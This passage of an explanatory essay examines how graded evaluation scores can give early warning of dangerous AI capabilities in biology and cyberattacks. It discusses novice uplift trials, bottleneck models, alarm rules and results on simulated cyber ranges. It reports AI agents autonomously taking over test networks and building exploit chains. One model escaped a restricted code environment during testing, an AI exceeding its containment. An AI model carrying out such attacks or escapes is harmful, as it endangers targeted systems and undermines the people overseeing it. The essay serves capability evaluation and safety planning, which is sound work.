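The model multiplies the expected harm by 16 for both people, because each had only a one-in-16 chance of passing the first four steps without it. But the increase is 47 units for one person and less than one unit for the other. A model can therefore raise a risk sixteenfold and still leave it small. The hardest remaining step, or bottleneck, limits the absolute increase but doesn't affect the ratio.

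The 80 percent can also be an average over many attempts. If a model passes each of the five steps 80 percent of the time, independently, it completes all five without help in about 33 percent of attempts.

Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as $N\times P\times h$, where $N$ is the number of attempts a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds and $h$ is the harm from each success. Making the early steps easier can raise $N$ as well as $P$, because more people may try. In the table's last row, the model would raise attempts from ten to 1,000 a year and expected successes from 0.006 to ten.

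An AI model that takes over some steps also changes who is likely to succeed. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled biological threats from attackers of different strengths, with weak attackers far more numerous than strong ones. When an attack requires many steps, the culprit is most likely to be a strong attacker, but as the number of steps falls, the culprit quickly becomes more likely to be a weak one.

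Suppose there are 1,000 weak attackers for every strong one. A strong attacker passes each step 90 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent. In a ten-step chain, strong attackers produce about 59 times as many successes in total as weak ones. If a model reliably does seven of the steps for everyone, weak attackers produce about 37 times as many as strong ones.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) uses Sandberg and Nelson's result to argue that an AI tool can raise biological risk without affecting every step. It judges that ESM3, a protein design model, could make four of the seven steps in a standard chain easier, but calls this judgement subjective. An attacker would still have to complete those four steps, and if they have almost no chance at one of the other three, the absolute risk stays low.

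### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks without human guidance. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Three core tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

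Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the result is also very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

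They had also chosen an intermediate milestone for each task in advance. The table gives the share of participants who reached the milestone and the share who completed the task.

| Task | Milestone, with AI | Milestone, internet only | Completed, with AI | Completed, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75% | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 29% | 24% | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 13% | 13% | 18% | 12% |
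| RNA measurement (not a core task) | 18% | 9% | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, although the one for completing cell culture came close. The virus production results also show that a milestone may not be necessary. More participants with AI completed the task than reached its milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. This may be partly because the researchers lowered the bar for completing the task after the study, before they knew which results came from which group.

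The researchers then divided the four tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with AI was ahead on 21 of them, all except the final step of molecular cloning. A statistical model estimated the probability that AI helped participants get further at 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task. Being ahead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are not independent. If more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to lead at every later step too.

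In molecular cloning, more participants reached the milestone with AI than without it (22 compared with 18), but fewer completed the task (12 compared with 14). Chance could explain the lower completion rate in numbers this small, and so could AI helping weaker participants reach the milestone. But the models also frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates.

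Completing all the core tasks is the more relevant outcome, but the trial measured progress on individual steps more precisely. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's summary, explains that so few people completed everything that one or two lucky participants can change the result. Together, the outcomes suggest that mid-2025 models helped novices get further but did not greatly increase the number who finished. A moderate increase remains possible. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62).

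Even completing all the core tasks would not have amounted to a full attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did not combine the tasks into one continuous project. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey in which forecasters associated a fivefold improvement in a future repeat of the trial with only a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

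AI helped novices much more on biology tasks that they could do on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The two experiments used different tasks, so the difference in results can't be attributed to physical work alone. Still, the difference shows that estimating the risk of a whole project from the parts people can do on a computer could be misleading.

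### Novices with chatbots, then agents without novices

The research organisation RAND ran a similar trial on cyberattacks for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. RAND gave 157 participants of different skill levels three simulated attacks, each made up of a series of questions. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

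As in the biology trial, AI made little measurable difference to complete success. Most estimated effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the two harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

AI helped novices most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that it gave them basic skills or the motivation to continue, rather than making them better at every step. In the expected-harm formula, this kind of help could raise the number of people who attempt an attack, even if few finish.

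The same group got a very different result in a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), when they gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in less than an hour, for a total of under $20. Human participants had been given up to eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge and intervened only when processes stalled.

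In this experiment, the researchers operated the agents themselves, rather than having novices do so as in the earlier trial, and there was no control group. One model also used progress that another had already made on the same system. The experiment therefore shows that agents could solve the challenges, but not how many novices would succeed with the agents' help. The challenges also had no defenders who could detect an attack and respond.

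Still, the contrast shows how quickly AI can supply the missing steps. In the trial, people had to understand a chatbot's advice and carry it out, and few could do so for a whole attack, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself. RAND published the trial in May 2026, but its follow-up describes what AI could do in April, so the novices' failures were no longer reassuring by the time the results appeared.

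Biology does not have to follow the same pattern, because an agent that runs commands needs a person or a machine to do physical laboratory work. Anterola and colleagues argue that automated laboratories and biological design tools are weakening this barrier. None of the studies they cite demonstrates a complete path to a weapon, and they conclude only that the barrier may not last.

### How much weight to give partial progress

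The best argument for taking partial progress seriously is that preparation takes time. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the biology trial, writes in a post for METR (2026) that recent safeguards against biological and similar misuse probably took teams of engineers months to develop. Trials are slow too. Four people worked on the biology trial for more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. A company that waited for evidence of full success before starting work on safeguards would leave its models without adequate ones for months.

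Waiting is especially risky because a new tool or a skilled accomplice could supply the missing step at once. Booz Allen also argues that models that can complete only part of an intrusion already reduce the time and expertise an attacker needs.

The argument against treating partial progress as a sign of risk is that one hard step can block the whole task. Completing the easier steps can then raise a model's score without making the whole task more likely to succeed, and those steps are often the easiest to measure. Anterola and colleagues report that biological tests mostly cover knowledge and design, while the later practical stages have no agreed tests, so a model can score almost perfectly on the early stages while the chance of a successful attack barely changes.

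Experts have already overestimated the effect of such progress. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Specialists and experienced forecasters then predicted that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial, compared with 12 percent of those without it. In fact, 5.2 percent of those with AI and 6.6 percent of those without it completed them. According to Righetti, the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, stating that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk, because they usually test individual tools rather than whole processes.

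By both arguments, the missing step is the most important thing to measure. Improvement at this bottleneck deserves a lot of weight, even if no one has completed the task, and higher scores on steps that attackers already find easy deserve little. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that cyber tests focus on bottlenecks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to concentrate safeguards on the steps that most obstruct attackers. Anterola and colleagues go further by proposing a biological risk threshold that only improvement at the bottleneck stages could trigger, but they acknowledge that the necessary data do not yet exist.

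Testers can also be wrong about which step is the bottleneck. Hong and colleagues expected cell culture to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of participants without AI completed it. Molecular cloning and virus production proved much harder than expected. A test that measured only the presumed bottleneck could miss the real one, so testers have good reason to keep recording progress on every step.

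How much evidence a company needs also depends on what it plans to do. Righetti distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards from when those safeguards must work reliably. Partial progress can justify starting development, even when the model still seems unable to complete the last step. Restricting a useful model calls for stronger evidence, such as improvement at the bottleneck or a known way to supply the missing step. But once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't recall them or reliably add safeguards, so partial progress should count for more before such a release.

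## Turning graded scores into an early warning, tested on cyber ranges

It is easier to decide what partial progress should lead to before a score comes in than afterwards, when a release may depend on the answer. An alarm rule fixes that decision in advance. It has four parts:

- **Score:** the measure to track, with the test, the token budget and the tools held constant.
- **Threshold:** the score at which the tester expects the dangerous capability to be present.
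- **Safety margin:** how far below the threshold the alarm goes off.
- **Response:** what the company then does, such as restricting access or starting work on safeguards.

OpenAI applied a rule of this kind in August 2026. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model has "Critical" cyber capability if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. The safety margin here is a degree of doubt rather than a number of points. OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused work with Astra that did not yet meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that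 the model met the threshold.

That alarm came 25 days before the confirmation, but it concerned a model that already existed. A rule that warns of a capability before any model has it must use the scores of weaker models.

### Lead time

Let $s$ be the best model's current score, $s^*$ the threshold and $v$ the number of points the best score gains each month. The lead time is the remaining gap divided by the rate of progress:

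$$T=\frac{s^*-s}{v}$$

If the alarm level is $m$ points below the threshold, the lead time when the score reaches that level is $m/v$. But testers check scores only at intervals. If the score passes the alarm level just after one test, they find out at the next, $\Delta$ months later. In the worst case, the lead time they have left is

$$T_{\text{worst}}=\frac{m}{v}-\Delta$$

Suppose the threshold is 40 points and the alarm level is 28, a margin of 12 points. The table shows how much warning this margin gives in the worst case.

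| Rate of progress | Tests every month | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | 5 months | 3 months | None |
| 4 points a month | 2 months | None | Alarm is 3 months late |

With tests every three months, a doubling in the rate of progress leaves no warning. Trends can speed up almost this much. When AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for cyber horizons from 8 months to 4.7, any lead time calculated from it became 41 percent shorter.

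A tester can also start from the time the response takes, $R$, and work out the margin it requires:

$$m=v\,(R+\Delta)$$

If safeguards take four months to build and tests are three months apart, the margin has to be 14 points at the slower rate and 28 at the faster one. The faster rate would put the alarm level at only 12 points out of 40, and many models that score 12 may be far from dangerous.

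The best score rises in steps, as developers finish new models, but these formulas assume that it rises gradually. If one model improves on the last by more than the safety margin, it can pass the alarm level and the threshold at the same time. Testing released models more often won't give an earlier warning in that case, but testing checkpoints during training might.

### Missed and false alarms

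A test can also fail to detect a capability that a model already has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It places danger on a single scale and estimates an AI system's level from the most severe danger that any test detects. Tests can overlook a danger but never report one that isn't there. If they detect danger at a constant rate $k$ per level, the chance of having noticed that a system now at level $y$ has passed the threshold $y^*$ is

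$$P(\text{noticed})=1-e^{-k(y-y^*)}$$

In the main example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5, and AI advances by one level per time step. Sensitive tests detect the crossing half a step late on average, and tests a quarter as sensitive detect it 1.5 steps late. The chance of never detecting it depends heavily on which levels the tests cover well.

| Test coverage | Chance of missing the crossing, sensitive tests | Chance of missing the crossing, weak tests |
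|---|---|---|
| The whole scale | Almost zero | Just under 10% |
| Good only up to level 6 | About 10% | 40% |
| Good only up to level 6, with the threshold set above that | Over 80% | Over 80% |

Concentrating the good tests above level 6 doesn't solve the problem either. If those tests are sensitive, the tester will probably notice the crossing eventually, but about one step later than with good tests throughout. Until then the tester badly underestimates the danger. The numbers are illustrative, and real dangers may not fit on one scale, but the example shows why a test suite needs tasks on both sides of the threshold.

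In this model nobody can detect a crossing before it happens, so a tester who wants a warning has to set the alarm level below the threshold. If the margin between the two is $m$ levels, the chance that the alarm goes off before the system reaches the threshold is $1-e^{-km}$, where $k$ is higher for more sensitive tests. The paper's results are consistent with $k=2$ for the sensitive tests and $k=0.5$ for the weak ones. With a margin of two levels, the sensitive tests give a warning 98 percent of the time and the weak ones 63 percent. Graded scores can help by raising $k$ below the threshold.

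Bova and colleagues assume that false alarms never happen, so their model cannot capture this drawback of a wide margin. Measurement error alone can produce false alarms. Suppose an AI model's true score is three points below the alarm level, and each measurement has a standard error of two points. A single test then has about a 7 percent chance of producing a false alarm. Across 12 independent tests of models at this level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56 percent. Frequent testing shortens delays but increases this risk, unless the rule requires a second test to confirm the first.

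An accurate score can also set off a false alarm if a bottleneck still keeps the AI from completing the whole task. False alarms of either kind do lasting harm. Bova and colleagues warn that people facing a tight deadline may dismiss real warnings as false positives and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal.

### The Last Ones

AISI's simulated networks allow a rough test of such a rule. The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, starts with exploring the network and ends with taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The network has a deliberately weak route and no defenders, and setting off security alerts carries no penalty.

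In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished three of ten runs, making it the first model to finish any. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI dates Opus 4.6 to February 2026, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the gap was five to nine weeks. The table shows how much warning different alarm levels would have given.

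| Alarm level (average steps) | First model to reach it | Warning before the first finished run |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 to 9 weeks |
| 17 to 22 | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| 23 or more | A later model | None |

Even five to nine weeks is a generous estimate, because it assumes that AISI tested Opus 4.6 on the day of its release and acted immediately, and because Mythos Preview existed before Anthropic announced it. Righetti noted that safeguards can take months to build, so this warning would probably have been too short to develop them from scratch. An alarm set below 16 might have gone off for an earlier model and left more time.

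The lead-time formula would also have given the wrong date. The average rose by six steps in about two months, or three steps a month. Even a tester who knew this rate in February and set the threshold at an average of 32 steps would have predicted the first completion in July, because the remaining 16 steps would take more than five months at that rate. The first completion came in April because a model can finish some of its runs while its average is still below 32.

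The averages also didn't show how unevenly the runs had improved. Mythos Preview's ten runs completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in the three runs that finished. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average. Around four-fifths of the rise in the average came from runs finishing, the event the score was meant to predict.

Better scores for early warning would be the furthest step that any run reaches and the share of runs that get past each difficult stage. AISI's charts do show the best and worst runs for each number of tokens used. The token limit also affects the timing of a warning, because Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. A lower limit would have reduced the step counts and delayed the warning, while a higher one might have brought it forward.

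Later results from the same range are difficult to rank because they come from only ten runs per model. AISI reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its first result as two of ten, which AISI's later report raised to three. Even the difference between three and six successes could easily be chance.

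### Stuck before the specialised part

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which operates physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it, but AISI cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the office-network sections of the range.

A count of steps would have had the same weakness, since it would have stayed low however good the model was at the parts it never reached. AISI reported the newer version's successes about a month after the first version's failure. The model may already have been able to do much of the industrial part and only had to get past the earlier obstacle, or it may have improved throughout. The finished runs alone are not enough to tell which is right. The answer affects lead time, because in the first case clearing one obstacle was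 enough, whereas in the second several abilities had to improve.

Starting some runs from a prepared state just after the office-network sections would have helped to tell them apart. Their success rate would be approximate, as milestone estimates are, but even a rough figure for the industrial part would have been more useful in April than a failure caused by something else.

### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and it follows many of the defensive practices real companies use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has no deliberately planted way in, so a model has to find its own route.

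Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Small samples can't explain a change this large. At 95 percent confidence, 11 successes out of 11 imply a true success rate of at least 76 percent. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had about a dozen attempts, its true rate was at most about 22 percent.

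A measure of partial progress would be most valuable for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have been close to success or nowhere near it. Thesis9 and Constantin (2026), whose *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* draws on AISI's technical report, record only that it failed, not how many stages it reached. Such a number is harder to define without a planted route, because there is no fixed list of steps to count. Testers could instead use milestones that don't depend on the route, such as the number of machines the model controls or the level of access it has gained. AISI thought that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, which is another reason to treat its score of zero with caution.

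Scores on the older range, The Last Ones, gave no useful indication of how close a model was to solving the newer and harder one, Zero Energy. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result of any model on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, but could not solve Zero Energy at all. The next model solved Zero Energy completely.

Several features of the test limit what it shows about real attacks. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which is the right choice for a warning about capability, but it means the results describe what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do. No security team was watching the network, and the simulation had no real users or cloud systems. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started inside the network,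 so the results provide little evidence about breaking in from outside. The error probably doesn't explain the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models, since Thesis9 describes it as affecting the models generally. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

Once a model succeeds every time, its success rate can't rise, but continuous measures such as time and cost can still show improvement. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about two and a half times as many attempts with GPT-6.2 Astra.

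Zero Energy came too late to be an early warning. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*, and announced its concerns about Astra only 29 days later. When AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI had already rated that model's predecessor Critical. In the lead-time formula, $\Delta$ has to include the time needed to build a harder test when models outgrow the old one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

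### FrontierCyber and complete exploits

FrontierCyber, a test by Irregular, covers many separate targets instead of one long attack. A model has to reach a stated goal on real, current software or hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. Irregular had grouped the challenges by expected difficulty.

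| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

These results give little support for treating success at one difficulty level as a warning of success at the next. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The levels evidently capture only part of what makes a challenge difficult for a model. Neither model solved an elite challenge, and their scores of zero don't show whether GPT-6 Astra came closer than its predecessor did. Irregular uses partial progress to adjust its difficulty estimates after the runs, but these headline results count only solved challenges.

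The rate of progress before GPT-6 Astra would also have misled forecasters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes GPT-5.6 Sol as only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, at a similar or slightly higher cost per success. Forecasters extending that trend would have expected another small improvement, but GPT-6 Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges.

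Changes to the test can also distort the rate. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10 percent, in the earlier assessment and 15 percent on the later version of the test. Comparing the earlier figure with GPT-6 Astra's 38 percent would suggest that success had almost quadrupled. Irregular avoided this mistake by comparing both models on the same version.

Exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, provide the clearest case of partial results coming before complete ones. A serious attack on a well-protected system often has to chain several exploits, because each one gets past only one layer of defence. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol in cooperation with OpenAI and found that the model could discover and exploit individual unknown flaws, including in phones and a widely used database. In one case it escaped from a restricted environment for running code. But it was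 clearly limited against hardened targets and could not reliably carry out many kinds of operation from start to finish.

One generation later, OpenAI reported that Astra had completed full exploit chains in expert-led assessments. It combined previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical, so its ratings also put the two models in the right order.

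However, the partial work was a poor guide to timing. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, yet the later model still did not produce complete chains. Whether a model's exploits were judged partial or complete also depended on who tested it. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra exploited a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine, but with the browser's content sandbox, one of its main protective layers, switched off. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Different targets, tools or amounts of effort could explain the disagreement between testers. A tester who found only partial exploits might therefore be testing a model that could already produce complete ones.

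OpenAI's exploit-development benchmarks show another limit. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws, so the benchmark can't measure further improvement. OpenAI also suspected that some of the material had been in the training data. It built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these flaws, Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

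### Direction, order and date

Graded scores correctly indicated the direction of progress, some well in advance. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single skills such as finding a flaw in a program. A year later, AISI reported that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them and had finished a whole range. Anyone following these tasks had up to a year's notice that longer attacks were becoming more feasible. But no one knew what success rate on the tasks would mean that a model could link the skills together.

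The scores also predicted fairly well which models would succeed first. When AISI first tested GPT-5.5, it solved 71.4 percent of the expert tasks, according to Digital Watch, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Only the top two had finished The Last Ones. This is limited evidence that the scores are useful for prediction, because newer models usually do better on everything. Ranking OpenAI's models by release date alone would have given the right order on Zero Energy, and AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on that range, which would be a harder check.

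The step counts on The Last Ones gave at most nine weeks' notice, and extrapolating the rate of improvement would have given a completion date three months too late. Thesis9 reports that AISI repeatedly revised its forecasts upwards during 2026. An alarm rule that depended on an accurate date would have failed, but a rule to start preparing once models completed half of The Last Ones would at least have gone off before the first success.

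Graded scores are more useful for estimating when an existing capability will spread. AISI used them to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, are behind the best closed ones. On its ranges, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. Opus 4.5 had never finished The Last Ones, so counting finished runs could not have shown that the two models performed similarly. Mythos Preview first finished that range in April, and adding seven months gives November 2026 as a rough date for an open-weight model to do the same. The estimate is uncertain because the lag changes. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier measurements, so defenders have less time than the older figures suggest.
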